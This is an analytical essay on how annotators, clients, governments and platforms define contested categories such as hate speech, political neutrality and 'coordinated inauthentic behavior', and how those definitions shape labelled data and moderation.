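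Some disagreement among annotators does not follow any known group. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, looked for comments whose ratings fell into opposing camps and tried to match the camps to annotators' characteristics. They linked some splits to ethnicity in three datasets, but not in Sap and colleagues' data. For some comments, every group of three or more annotators was divided. Most of those comments had only five or six ratings, so a camp may have existed among the public but had too few members on the panel to be detected. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos estimate that about 20 annotators per comment are enough to attribute such splits fairly reliably, but many datasets have three to five.

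### When the pool decides the label

Most projects reduce the annotators' answers to one label by majority vote. Suppose 20% of group A and 80% of group B would call a comment hateful. If the pool of annotators is 70% A and 30% B, the share who call it hateful is 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 80% = 38%, and the label is "not hateful". If the proportions are reversed and nothing else changes, the share is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 80% = 62%, and the label is "hateful".

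These figures assume that the whole pool votes. If a project draws three annotators at random for each comment, luck matters as well:

| | Pool 70% A, 30% B | Pool 30% A, 70% B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the pool calling the comment hateful | 38% | 62% |
| Label if the whole pool votes | Not hateful | Hateful |
| Chance that three random annotators produce "hateful" | 32% | 68% |

With three annotators, nearly a third of such comments would get the opposite label from the one the whole pool of annotators would have chosen. A model trained on many of these comments would learn roughly what the pool thinks, with a lot of noise. Paying for more annotators from the same pool would reduce the noise, but the effect of the pool's make-up would remain.

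*Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, identifies two assumptions behind majority voting: that a true label exists and is worth having, and that the annotators' consensus reveals it. Storing the fraction of annotators who chose a label, instead of the majority's answer, does not remove the effect of who was in the pool, since the fraction is 0.38 in one case and 0.62 in the other. Researchers could weight the answers to match a population, but they would have to choose between the country's adults, the platform's users and the people the comment attacks. Jury learning, a method from Gordon and colleagues, requires an operator to state that choice openly.

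Annotator pools are rarely balanced by chance. Sap and colleagues screened crowdworkers to get a diverse group, but the annotators in their first study were still 85% white and 59% liberal. They note that the creators of some earlier hate speech datasets had picked crowdworkers for their liberal views. That choice might be defensible for a dataset about racism, but a buyer who sees only the finished labels would not know about it.

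The example also makes groups look more uniform than they are. One in five members of group B disagrees with the rest, so a project that hires one annotator to represent group B might hire one of the dissenters. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed slurs, starts from the hypothesis that members of a community will often disagree about whether a post containing a slur is hateful.

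### Working out an annotator's rules from their labels

A vote also doesn't record why annotators disagreed. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes of disagreement, each with its own remedy. Annotators may misunderstand the task and need better training. The written policy may be unclear and need rewriting. Or annotators may hold different values, in which case someone has to decide whose views count. It is hard to find the cause by asking annotators, because written reasons take time to collect and people often cannot accurately report how they reached a decision.

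The researchers, most of them at Apple, instead inferred each annotator's rules from the labels. They first asked a language model to list every word or phrase relevant to safety in a public collection of chatbot conversations. They merged similar entries, which left 483 concepts, such as "ammunition". A program then marked which concepts appeared in each text, usually about ten. The concepts describe what a text mentions, not whether the mention is harmful. Finally, the researchers fitted a small model for each annotator that uses the concepts to predict whether the annotator would label a text "unsafe". One version adds up the concepts' weights, and the other learns rules of the form "unsafe if the text contains both this and that". A person can read either version as a list of what the annotator objects to and compare it with another annotator's list.

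They tested the method on annotators whose rules they already knew. They told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the inferred lists correctly showed the difference. They also tried it on five language models that were labelling text without such instructions. The small models reproduced between 71% and 83% of the labels on new text, although the paper's abstract gives the accuracy as above 80%. The version with explicit rules caught only 47% to 78% of the texts that the annotators had called unsafe, so an inferred list doesn't fully explain how an annotator decides.

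To study human annotators, Oesterling and colleagues used DICES-350, a set of 350 conversations between users and chatbots, each rated by 123 people. The annotators had to judge whether the chatbot's reply was safe, however offensive the user had been. Safety experts had also labelled the conversations. The researchers inferred rules from the experts' labels and compared them with the rules they inferred for each annotator.

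Some annotators flagged conversations in which the user said something harmful and the chatbot replied safely. The researchers treat this as a mistake, since the annotators seem to have judged the whole conversation rather than just the reply. Others objected when a chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had called such replies safe, but the policy did not clearly cover them, so the researchers attribute these disagreements to its unclear wording.

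To look for differences in values, researchers inferred rules from the majority view within each demographic group. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot replied warmly about the wonders of nature and asked, "Have you seen Mount Everest?" Millennials considered the reply unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, a chatbot suggested tea for a cough. Annotators with college degrees labelled this unsafe, perhaps because they took it as medical advice, while those with a high school education or less labelled it safe.

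The method finds where annotators differ, but people decide which of the three causes explains each difference. An annotator who flags a chatbot for changing the subject may have found the instructions unclear, or may believe that anyone who hears a racist remark has a duty to object. Either reason would produce the same labels and the same inferred rule. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that unclear wording and differing values are often hard to separate, and that their method identifies what annotators disagree about but not why. Their evidence for mistakes is the most convincing, because the instructions specified which part of the conversation to judge.

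They also found that most demographic groups had rules that picked out conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority had called safe. They suggest adding such rules to the majority's model so that it covers everyone's concerns. But in their models a concept can only make a text count as less safe, so adding a group's rules can only increase the number of flags. This would not help speakers of African-American English who think that the majority flags too much of their ordinary speech.

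### What a precise guideline can settle

A platform that does not want its annotators' values in the labels might argue that a precise enough guideline will keep them out. The hate speech experiment supports this to some extent, since detailed guidelines raised kappa from 0.15 to 0.78. In the example with groups A and B, suppose the guideline's author counts a slur as hateful even in a joke, and 95% of each group follows the guideline. The comment then gets the label "hateful" whether the pool is mostly A or mostly B. If the author exempts jokes instead, and 95% of each group follows that, the comment gets the opposite label with the same high agreement. The guideline's author now makes the decision that used to depend on the mix of annotators.

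*Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2022) sets out the choices that someone writing a labelling rule has to make, including whether insults against a socially dominant group count as hate speech. The rule can include them, exclude them, or count them only under stricter conditions, such as when they call for violence. "All men are worthless" is hate speech under the first option but not under the other two. Annotators could apply any of the three with almost perfect agreement. The writer must also decide whether it matters who is speaking, since members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur that others use against them. Khurana and colleagues think these choices should depend on the system's purpose. A platform that wants a pleasant atmosphere might choose a broad definition, and a system that helps police enforce a criminal law might use a narrow one. Choosing the purpose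 is also a value judgement, and a customer who commissions the labels may be the one who makes it.

High agreement may also hide disagreement about the rule. In *Let Guidelines Guide You*, Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) gave two pairs of annotators 200 sentences from news articles and 12 written criteria for telling subjective sentences from objective ones. One pair labelled each sentence subjective or objective. The other pair never saw the labels and recorded which criteria applied to each sentence, and the researchers derived the labels from those. The two annotators in that pair chose different criteria for 115 sentences, but for 66 of them the criteria led to the same label, so an ordinary agreement score would have counted those 66 as agreement.

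The pair who chose labels said they consulted the guideline mainly for hard cases and relied increasingly on their own criteria. They may have absorbed the rules by then, but there is no way to tell from their labels. Recording the criteria took about two and a half times as long as choosing labels. The study had four annotators and a topic much less heated than hate speech, so it can't establish how often this happens in moderation, but it shows why a manager who checks only the labels may not notice that two annotators understand a policy differently. If the platform later changes one of the criteria, their labels may start to diverge.

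No guideline can cover every post, either. Röttger and colleagues point out that even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation, and that annotators have to use their own judgement where the text doesn't settle the label. They cite earlier work by Sap and colleagues in which prompts written to counter racial bias reduced but did not remove it. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* cites a finding by Waseem that amateurs labelled more text as hate speech than experts did, even after both were trained. With a good guideline, such differences should mostly affect borderline posts, which people are also most likely to appeal.

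Röttger and colleagues see a clear advantage in writing the rule down, because people can then read, criticise and reject it, which they could not do with the unrecorded opinions of ten crowdworkers. But this works only if the rule is published, and companies do not always publish the instructions that their moderators and annotators follow. The 300 pages of guidelines that Facebook's moderators were using became public in 2021 only because a whistleblower revealed them.

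## How do a client's wishes reach the people who label?

Platforms and AI developers often pay other companies to label data, so whoever writes a guideline may never meet the people who apply it. Some clients post tasks on a crowdsourcing platform, where people working from home earn a few cents or dollars per task. Others hire a labelling firm, which trains annotators and checks their work before delivering it. Outsiders seldom learn which firm labelled which data. In 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta refused to name the annotation services they had used for their AI models, according to SOMO, a Dutch group that researches multinationals. Most of what is known about the work comes from researchers who persuaded companies to give them access.

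### From an email to a label

Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (*Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, 2020) describe several weeks of fieldwork in 2019 at two labelling firms. The one in Buenos Aires employed about 200 data workers, mainly young people from very poor neighbourhoods, at the legal minimum wage of $1.70 an hour. The one in Sofia paid about 60 freelancers, nearly all refugees from the Middle East. The researchers watched projects, read clients' instructions and conducted 24 interviews, including some with managers at other labelling firms and with staff at a Berlin company that buys labelled images. They chose firms that deliberately recruit poor or displaced people, partly because they expected tensions over power to be more visible there, so the two firms may not be typical.

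One client of the Sofia firm wanted to train a facial recognition model for mobile phones. It sent typical phone photographs, such as selfies and family groups, with short instructions by email. Annotators had to draw a box around each face and label it male or female. They then chose an age band, with "old" starting at 65, and one of seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or Afroamerican. The list had no separate entry for people from the Middle East, where the annotators came from.

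The firm's founder, whom the paper calls Eva, dealt with the client and did the final quality control. She didn't know where the photographs came from or whether the people in them had agreed to this use. An annotator called Ali briefed the others and checked their boxes. When a researcher said she would have struggled to tell whether a woman was over 65, Ali zoomed in on the skin around the woman's eyes and replied, "Everything is clear!" He recalled that nobody had asked him about the project. Eva said they would ask the client if a question did come up, and that "we usually obey everything that they say".

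### Who settles a doubtful case

Annotators at both firms took their doubts to a superior more often than they discussed them with each other. Miceli and colleagues describe roughly this route:

| Who | What they do with the rule | What they do with a doubtful item |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Writes the guideline and often supplies the software, with its menu of labels | Gives the final answer |
| Project manager or team leader | Explains the guideline to the team | Decides, or passes the question up |
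| Annotator | Picks a label from the menu | Asks a reviewer or the team leader |
| Reviewer or quality analyst | Checks labels against the guideline | Corrects the label, or asks the client |

Elisabeth, a reviewer in Buenos Aires, recalled a project in which she had been sure of her interpretation until the client rejected it. She concluded that she "had been wrong all along", not that the instructions were unclear.

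A large company that might become a client once sent the same firm footage of a petrol station and asked the team to count the vehicles and invent its own classes for them. The team found this harder than following instructions. The company hadn't said, for example, whether police cars needed their own class. Nati, the quality analyst, said the team tried to guess what the client would value most.

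Miceli and colleagues explain this with the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of symbolic power, the authority to impose a classification that people then accept as natural. They think annotators come to see the categories as self-evident and take it for granted that whoever pays should decide what the categories mean.

The evidence for the second claim is good, since annotators, managers and the outside experts all told the researchers that quality means doing what the client expects. The first is harder to establish. An annotator who calls a label obvious may have absorbed the client's view, may already have agreed with it, or may want to avoid trouble. Many of the Sofia interviews were in simple English, which the researchers admit limited the answers. Anna, an intern at the firm, suspected that staff lacked the vocabulary to discuss race and gender with the refugees. She also thought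 clients would prefer a firm "that doesn't ask too many questions".

### How disagreement becomes error

None of the projects in that study involved judging posts. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) came closer to content moderation. It draws on 210 instruction documents and 55 interviews, mostly with workers on three crowdsourcing platforms in Venezuela and at a labelling firm in Argentina. The Argentine staff appear under the same code names as in the earlier paper, so the two studies are not independent evidence about labelling firms, but the material on platforms is new.

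Several of the Venezuelan tasks required workers to apply contested labels. One guideline defined hate speech as discrimination, disparagement, negativity or violence based on a "protected attribute", and offered two answers, "Hate Speech" and "None". Many of these tasks took their protected groups from American law, which, for example, does not cover economic class. Gonzalo, who labelled social media posts for hate speech, said the examples in the instructions were much simpler than the posts he had to judge. He believed clients would not count a sentence like "kick the latinos out" as hateful and would mark him wrong if he did. In a task on racist images, the researchers found a meme showing figures in kippahs inside an oven. They considered it plainly antisemitic, but the client had instructed workers not to label this kind of content "racist".

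A Venezuelan worker who disagreed had almost nobody to tell. Two of the platforms gave workers no way to comment on a task, and the menus did not let them add a label. One worker, Juan, said that people who asked questions in his platform's official chat group got banned. Workers turned to each other instead and wrote guides in Spanish on how to do a hate speech task without losing access to it.

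Software scored workers' answers in three ways. It gave workers the same item twice and treated a changed answer as spam. It compared their answers with existing labels. It also compared workers with each other and treated the most common answer as correct, though the researchers inferred this third method from interviews and earlier work on Amazon's platform. Workers typically earned about $20 a week, at a time when the researchers put the national minimum wage at around $1 a month. Those with low scores could be banned, and anyone banned before reaching the minimum payout lost the money they had already earned. In one set of instructions, workers read that the client valued their "individual opinion" and that anyone who gave low-quality responses would be "banned and not paid".

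Suppose a client prepares a test of 100 posts and demands 98% accuracy. Four of the posts resemble Gonzalo's sentence, and the client has marked all four "not hateful". One annotator agrees with the client about the other 96 but calls these four hateful, scores 96% and loses the task. Another also thinks they are hateful but gives the answer she expects the client to want, so she scores 100% and stays. After a few rounds, nearly everyone left will give the client's answer, whatever they believe, and a check against other workers' answers will then penalise any newcomer who doesn't. The finished dataset will show very high agreement, which a buyer could easily take as a sign that people find the category clear.

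Labelling firms apply the pressure less bluntly, through targets and repeated checks. *Whose AI Dream?* (Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan, 2022) draws on interviews with 25 annotators in India, 10 people who manage annotation in several countries, and 12 engineers and researchers who use the results, mainly in the United States, Israel and Britain. Most of the annotators labelled images for self-driving cars. They had daily targets for quantity and accuracy, and managers tended to raise the quantity target as soon as most people could meet it. One annotator's target rose from 30 images to 65. A quality analyst checked every label produced by a group of four or five annotators, then a senior analyst checked a sample, and finally a project manager reviewed the work. After these checks, accuracy was usually about 98%. Corrections to rejected work did not count towards the day's target, so an annotator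 who stuck to her own reading would have to make them in unpaid time.

These annotators did not describe formal punishments for missing a target. But most contracts lasted 12 to 18 months, and one woman said companies fired people as soon as a project ended.

Clients could also reject work for breaking a rule that did not exist when the annotators did it. One client rejected a set of road images because the team had not separated dry grass from gravel, which the original guideline had not asked for. The annotator who told the researchers about it thought the distinction was sometimes pointless, because the car would keep 30 centimetres away from any object it detected and so would never reach grass behind a fence. Nobody acted on his objection, and people took it for laziness. Whether an image shows grass or gravel is at least a matter of fact, but when a client rejects a label of "hateful"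 in the same way, the annotator has only the client's word for what the right answer was.

The interviews in these three studies date from 2019 to 2021. More recent accounts suggest that the working conditions have persisted and are not confined to poor countries. The Alphabet Workers Union's *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025) draws on a survey of 160 American data workers and reports similar problems. In *This is Capitalism* (2026), Luciana describes impossible productivity targets at an outsourcing company in Spain that works for Apple, and accuses Apple of playing its suppliers off against each other to lower prices. Both accounts come from people campaigning for better conditions, and neither measures how often a client's view overrides an annotator's.

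### Apple's guidelines before and after March 2025

In September 2025 Politico reported on two versions of a guideline that Apple had given to annotators at TransPerfect, an outsourcing company. One version was from 2024 and the other from March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to the presidency. About 200 people in TransPerfect's Barcelona office were rating the answers of Apple's AI models. Ratings like these can be used to train a model as well as to test it, so changing the guideline can change the model's answers.

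According to 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*, the 2025 version of the guidelines no longer had sections on "intolerance" and "systemic racism". It added diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) policies, vaccines, elections, Gaza and Taiwan to a list of "sensitive" topics that already included gun control and LGBTQ+ rights. Annotators also had to pay closer attention to what the model said about Trump's supporters and Apple. AppleInsider's *Apple's AI training guideline update twisted into political conspiracy*, which is much more sympathetic to the company, adds that a note on the harm discrimination does replaced the deleted passages. The 125-page document mentioned Trump 11 times, up from 3, and Apple asked annotators to flag content that might disparage its executives.

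According to AppleInsider, annotators were supposed to look closely at answers on topics marked as controversial and expect more context and evidence. The topics were not banned. An answer that praised a company's diversity programme in one sentence might have earned a good rating in 2024 and a worse one in 2025. Politico found no change in how the model should ultimately behave towards Trump.

Apple said that claims it had shifted its approach or policy were "completely false", and that it regularly updated the topics it used for evaluation. TransPerfect's co-chief executive, Phil Shawe, also called the claims completely false, and said that his company had received more than 70 updates in a year, none of which changed any policy. Politico noted that Shawe had not said which claims he meant, and 9to5Mac pointed out that Apple did not deny the specific edits. The denials and the report may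 both be accurate, because a company can keep its general principles while rewriting the instructions that annotators use to apply them.

The two documents show what annotators had to do at two different times, but not who asked for the edits or why. Apple may have wanted to please the new administration, which was attacking diversity programmes. It may also, as AppleInsider suggests, have added topics because people had begun to argue about them more, which would have produced many of the same changes. That explains additions such as Gaza better than it explains the deletion of a section on systemic racism, though Apple may have had other reasons for the deletion. Outsiders could narrow down the possibilities if they had the intermediate versions and a record of who requested each edit. Apple could test whether the edits mattered by having annotators rate the same few hundred answers under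 both versions and counting how many ratings changed.

The instruction about Apple's executives is easier to interpret. It protects the client's reputation, and most companies would probably want something like it. But if Apple counted criticism of its executives as "harmful" and published a harm score without explaining what it included, the score would be misleading.

### "Ideological neutrality" in government contracts

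The US government has publicly written a contested category into its purchasing rules. In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which limits federal agencies to language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office (OMB), sets them out. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas".

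Hardly anyone calls their own beliefs dogma, so somebody has to decide which beliefs count as dogma. The order partly decides this by naming diversity, equity and inclusion among the ideological biases it is meant to keep out, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025). Suppose an official asks a model whether employers discriminate against Black applicants, and the model summarises experiments which found that they do. Citing the same memo, one assessor could pass the answer as truth-seeking and another could fail it for promoting a social agenda.

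Here the government is the customer, and its demands pass down a chain like the one in Sofia. The memo told agencies to update their procedures by 11 March 2026 and to bring existing contracts into line, according to Government Executive (2025). The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts to measure their model's political bias* (2025) reports that vendors must measure and disclose political bias in their models. They don't have to hand over sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, according to Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025). To measure bias, a vendor has to pick the questions and write a guide to scoring the answers, and that guide will probably do more than the memo to define "neutral". Crowell & Moring warn that vendors that don't comply may lose their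 contracts. A vendor that sells one model to everybody may find it cheaper to change that model for all its customers than to maintain a federal version.

Agencies have begun to apply the rules. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) told its buyers in a letter that agencies must enforce the two principles when they purchase language models. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, was still drafting its standard contract terms in August 2026. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined three other organisations that month in asking it to remove the "unbiased AI" requirements as ill-defined. They credited the agency with improving other parts of the draft, such as by dropping a clause that would have required models to produce outputs for "all lawful purposes".

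New contract terms and deadlines do not show that any model answers differently. To test that, researchers would need to compare a model's answers to the same political questions before and after its vendor accepted the terms. They would also have to rule out other reasons for a change. Apple's edits, for example, also made DEI a sensitive topic, but they came four months before the order.

### Is the client entitled to its own definition?

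A client might reply that this is ordinary business. An online marketplace is free to ban listings that another site would allow, and it needs prescriptive labelling to enforce the ban consistently. Even Miceli and colleagues say that standardisation is not harmful in itself, and they found that annotators often welcomed clear instructions.

This is a good reason for annotators not to simply follow their consciences. It doesn't justify refusing to pay them when they make honest mistakes, or ignoring them when they point out a flaw in the rule. The people whose faces or posts the client classifies also didn't agree to its definitions. And the client's right to choose a rule for its own product doesn't include a right to misdescribe the results.

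Suppose the client whose rule for racist images left out antisemitic memes applies that rule to 10,000 images, of which 300 break the rule and another 200 are antisemitic. If the client reports that 3% of the images broke its rule on racism, and publishes the rule, readers can see that it leaves out antisemitism and object. If the client reports that 3% of the images were racist, it presents its own choice as a measurement, and anyone who counts antisemitism as racism would put the figure at 5%. The annotators would do the same work in both cases and could get the same 98% accuracy score.

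Publishing the rule does not always prevent this. The American government published its two principles, but it calls them "unbiased". When a vendor says its model meets the terms of a federal contract, people can check that claim against the contract. If the vendor advertises the same model as politically neutral, it is asking the public to accept one customer's definition of neutrality.

Miceli and colleagues want datasets to come with a record of whose product the labels are for, whose reasoning shaped the categories and who settled disagreements. The Argentine firm already has some of this information, because it logs the changes its clients ask for so that it can prove it followed instructions if one of them complains. But clients may not want outsiders to read it. Another of the Sofia firm's customers, which had ordered labels for photographs of damaged cars, asked the researchers not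 to publish even the categories, because it considered them a competitive advantage.

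## What does "inauthentic" mean to a platform and to a firm that sells detection?

Facebook has published its definition of "inauthentic" since 2018 and revised it several times, so outsiders can see what it added and removed. Firms that sell detection to companies and governments use the same word but often measure something else.

### From misleading people to using fake accounts

Facebook first used the phrase "coordinated inauthentic behavior" (CIB) on 31 July 2018, when it removed 32 pages and accounts. In *Removing Bad Actors on Facebook* (Meta, 2018), it objected to networks of accounts that mislead others "about who they are, or what they're doing". Facebook was under pressure to show Congress that it had dealt with the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that had used fake accounts to influence the 2016 US election. *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and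 Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting* (François and douek, 2021) recounts that Facebook almost chose "coordinated inauthentic activity" but wanted to avoid the acronym CIA.

The 2018 wording could cover real people who hid their purpose as well as invented people. That October, Facebook removed 559 pages and 251 accounts for spam and CIB, according to a list in Gleicher (2018). In the same month, it took down seven pages where the activist Chris Metcalf promoted liberal news to 1.8 million followers. Facebook said legitimate groups also coordinate, but are open about who they are.

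In October 2019 Facebook narrowed its definition of coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) to campaigns in which fake accounts were "central to the operation". A network of real accounts that hid its purpose therefore no longer counted as CIB. *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, by Nathaniel Gleicher, who led Facebook's work on such campaigns, set out three tiers. The most serious was CIB by foreign actors or governments, which carried the broadest penalties, followed by other CIB. Other deceptive tactics, such as spam and fake engagement, counted as plain "inauthentic behavior", for which Facebook might only issue a warning or show the posts to fewer people.

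Gleicher argued that Facebook had to judge behaviour because most posts in these campaigns were not provably false and would have been acceptable from authentic speakers. He also wrote that Facebook did not act based on who was behind a campaign. The tiers partly contradict this, since a government that runs fake accounts faces a heavier penalty than a local business that does so.

### Two tests of the fake-account rule

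In September 2020 reporters found young people in Arizona posting similar messages in support of Donald Trump. The posts seemed to express their own views, according to The Washington Post's *Turning Point Action enlists teenagers in ‘troll farm’ spreading coordinated pro-Trump messaging*. One warned against trusting Anthony Fauci, the government scientist, and another claimed that postal voting would lead to fraud. The teenagers were working for Turning Point Action, a conservative youth organisation that had hired a marketing firm called Rally Forge.

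Facebook investigated and banned Rally Forge the following month, removing 202 Facebook accounts, 54 pages and 76 Instagram accounts (Gleicher 2020, *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior*). Many accounts used stock photographs and posed as right-leaning Americans, and some had posed as left-leaning ones in 2018. After Facebook's automated systems caught most of these accounts, the operation switched to what Gleicher called "thinly veiled personas", whose names differed slightly from those of the people running them. CyberScoop reported that Turning Point Action denied wrongdoing and referred questions about Rally Forge's activities to that firm.

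The invented people with stock photographs clearly break the rule, but the personas are harder to judge. Suppose an organisation pays a teenager called Katie Miller to post a sentence it has written. Her account is evidence of CIB if she posts as "Kate Millar" but a real account if she uses her own name, and either way readers don't know that somebody paid her. McGregor (2020) pointed out in *What Even Is 'Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior' on Platforms?* that campaigns routinely enlist supporters to post in coordination. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Analysis of an October 2020 Facebook Takedown* described most of what Facebook attributed to Rally Forge as "fairly standard political and issue-based advocacy work", but also found extensive use of fake accounts to leave comments.

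The second dispute concerned the Daily Wire, a conservative website founded by Ben Shapiro. Popular Information's *Facebook allows prominent right-wing website to break the rules*, published days after the 2019 update, identified 14 Facebook pages with more than 8 million followers combined. Many presented themselves as independent, but they promoted only the Daily Wire, and nearly all posted the same stories with the same text at the same time. Facebook replied that these were "real pages run by real people" and broke no rules. Popular Information's *The dirty secret behind Ben Shapiro's extraordinary success on Facebook* reported that the Daily Wire later had to acknowledge owning 13 of the pages, and described a second network of five.

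Facebook eventually acted over the second network because it found an undisclosed financial arrangement between the Daily Wire and the pages' owner, Mad World News, not because of inauthenticity. It temporarily reduced the reach of Mad World News and warned the Daily Wire, Gizmodo reported.

Metcalf lost his pages for conduct that looks similar to the Daily Wire's, and Popular Information suspected political favouritism. The rule had changed between the two decisions, so the different treatment doesn't prove favouritism. But Facebook could have cited the new rule when Popular Information asked, if it thought the rule explained the difference.

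Treating a campaign as inauthentic only if it uses fake accounts protects some ordinary politics. Without that rule, Facebook might have to treat a trade union that asks its members to post on the same morning as a manipulation campaign. The company also pointed out that real people sometimes share material from influence operations without knowing it, according to CJR's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* (2021). But the rule would let an owner use 14 real pages to create an impression of independent support, while forbidding another owner to do the same with 14 fake accounts.

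### Matters of degree

The legal scholar evelyn douek criticised the category in a 2020 Slate article, *What is coordinated inauthentic behavior on social media?* Her main example was a prank in which teenagers on TikTok reserved tickets for a Trump rally in Tulsa that they did not intend to attend. They deleted their videos after a day or two to hide the plan, and exchanged advice on getting phone numbers to sign up with false details. Many people found it funny. She asked how they would have reacted if followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory had done the same to a Biden rally.

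She wrote that coordination and authenticity "are not binary states but matters of degree". Someone has to decide how many accounts make a network, whether a hidden payment is as serious as a false name, and when a grassroots movement becomes an organised operation.

Gleicher answered on Twitter that the prank was not CIB because it used no fake accounts and misled people outside Facebook rather than its users. He said of the Daily Wire case that Facebook reserved the CIB label for the most egregious violations, and that the accounts were not fake. Both answers fit the 2019 policy. They show that Facebook could apply its rule to difficult cases, but not that the rule identifies the most deceptive campaigns.

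A platform can still define "inauthentic", but its definition affects which political groups lose their accounts. Outsiders can rarely check how Facebook applied its definition, because platforms hold most of the evidence about whether an account is fake. douek accepts that more openness might help people evade the rules, but thinks platforms keep too much secret.

The label also affects how much the public learns. François and douek explain that a network removed as CIB gets its own public description, while one removed as spam is only counted in a large total. A company can therefore use the CIB label to advertise its vigilance, or avoid it to escape scrutiny. By August 2021 Facebook had disclosed 157 campaigns, Google 65 and Twitter 38. None of the American campaigns on Facebook's list appeared on the other two, although the Turning Point network had operated on several platforms. Google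 and Twitter both listed Spamouflage, a large pro-China operation that Facebook's CIB reports left out. *Hoodwinked* (2020), a report by ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, warns that without better access to data, CIB removals may show Facebook "finding what it looks for".

Governments that send tips to a platform can influence where it looks for inauthentic activity. François and douek describe how the French government sent Facebook evidence of a Russian campaign in Africa while people linked to the French military were running their own covert campaign there. Facebook exposed the French network too. The reports that platforms publish on formal legal demands do not include such tips.

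### Real accounts, and the current policy

The rule's focus on fake accounts became a problem for Facebook after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. A leaked internal report on the "Stop the Steal" movement found that the company had "little policy around coordinated authentic harm", according to Inquirer's *FB cracks down on harmful real networks, using playbook against fakes*.

In September 2021 Facebook introduced a separate category, "coordinated social harm", for networks of mainly real users who organise to break its rules repeatedly and cause harm (Gleicher, 2021, *Removing New Types of Harmful Networks*). The policy let Facebook remove the core of such a network instead of dealing with each post separately. Facebook first used it against people associated with Querdenken, a German movement that opposed Covid restrictions, and removed fewer than 150 accounts, pages and groups,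 SpaceDaily reported. Gleicher cited hate speech, harmful health misinformation and incitement to violence, and said that Facebook was not banning all Querdenken content.

This extension let Facebook apply network-wide removals to real accounts, but it also made those removals depend on what people posted. Disputes over "hateful" and "harmful" could therefore determine whether a whole network was removed. François and douek complained that Facebook had defined neither "social" nor "harm", and had used the policy only once by the time they wrote.

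Meta, formerly Facebook, has since changed its definition of coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) again. Under its *Inauthentic Behavior* policy, "false identities" must be central to the operation, and the operators must use adversarial methods to avoid detection or appear authentic. The definition no longer requires them to aim mainly at manipulating public debate, so a sophisticated scam with no political purpose may now qualify. Meta also dropped its separate category for interference by governments but kept the one for foreign interference.

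Meta's written policy no longer explicitly bans misleading people about how popular something is, or about who owns or controls a page. Other rules may still cover some of this conduct, including the ban on deceiving users about the identity of the organisation behind an account. Meta defines inauthentic behaviour as deception by a network of "inauthentic assets" (accounts, pages and groups). This leaves much of the meaning to whoever decides that an asset is inauthentic.

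The table applies a plain reading of three versions to four kinds of conduct.

| Conduct | July 2018 | October 2019 | Current policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm invents people who comment on an election | CIB | CIB | CIB |
| One owner secretly runs many supposedly independent pages, using real accounts | CIB | At most plain inauthentic behaviour | Unclear |
| Paid supporters post supplied text under their own names | Possibly CIB | Not CIB | Not CIB |
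| Real members of a movement organise to break content rules | Not CIB | Not CIB | Not CIB, but "coordinated social harm" since 2021 |

### What detectors look for

Detection software usually looks for coordination between accounts, or for signs that an account is automated or fake. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2026) reviews 122 papers on coordination. A typical method records what each account did, with which content and when. It then links accounts that behave alike, such as by sharing the same web addresses, repeating the same text or hashtag, or acting within minutes of each other, and treats tightly linked clusters as suspected campaigns. A bot detector instead scores each account on features such as its age, its profile and how often it posts.

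To call similar posts suspicious, a researcher has to know how similar the posts of unconnected people would be. Statisticians call this kind of baseline a null model, and Mannocci and colleagues report that the field has no well-defined one. When a famous company changes its logo, thousands of strangers may share the same news story and repeat the same joke within an hour. A detector built on the assumption that people act independently will mistake this for a coordinated campaign.

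Real activists can produce every one of these signals. The Atlantic's *It’s Not Misinformation. It’s Amplified Propaganda* describes a message to supporters of Senator Bernie Sanders in July 2020 that gave them a hashtag, a time to start posting and instructions for avoiding spam filters. A real supporter with a sincere opinion who opened an account that day and pasted in a suggested line would match on timing, text, hashtag and account age. Even false identities can have innocent explanations. Mannocci and colleagues note that Arab Spring protesters used them to hide their names from their governments.

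*Towards a New Typology for ‘Coordinated Inauthentic Behaviour’* (Bruns, 2024) summarises a talk by the media researcher Richard Rogers, who found that influence operations and major media organisations can leave the same patterns of activity. Rogers gave the Daily Wire's pages as an example of coordination that Facebook allows because it shows no obvious adversarial intent.

A careful operator can avoid the signals by spacing out posts and rewording each one, and language models have made the rewording easy. Searches for duplicated text may increasingly flag honest people who copied a slogan.

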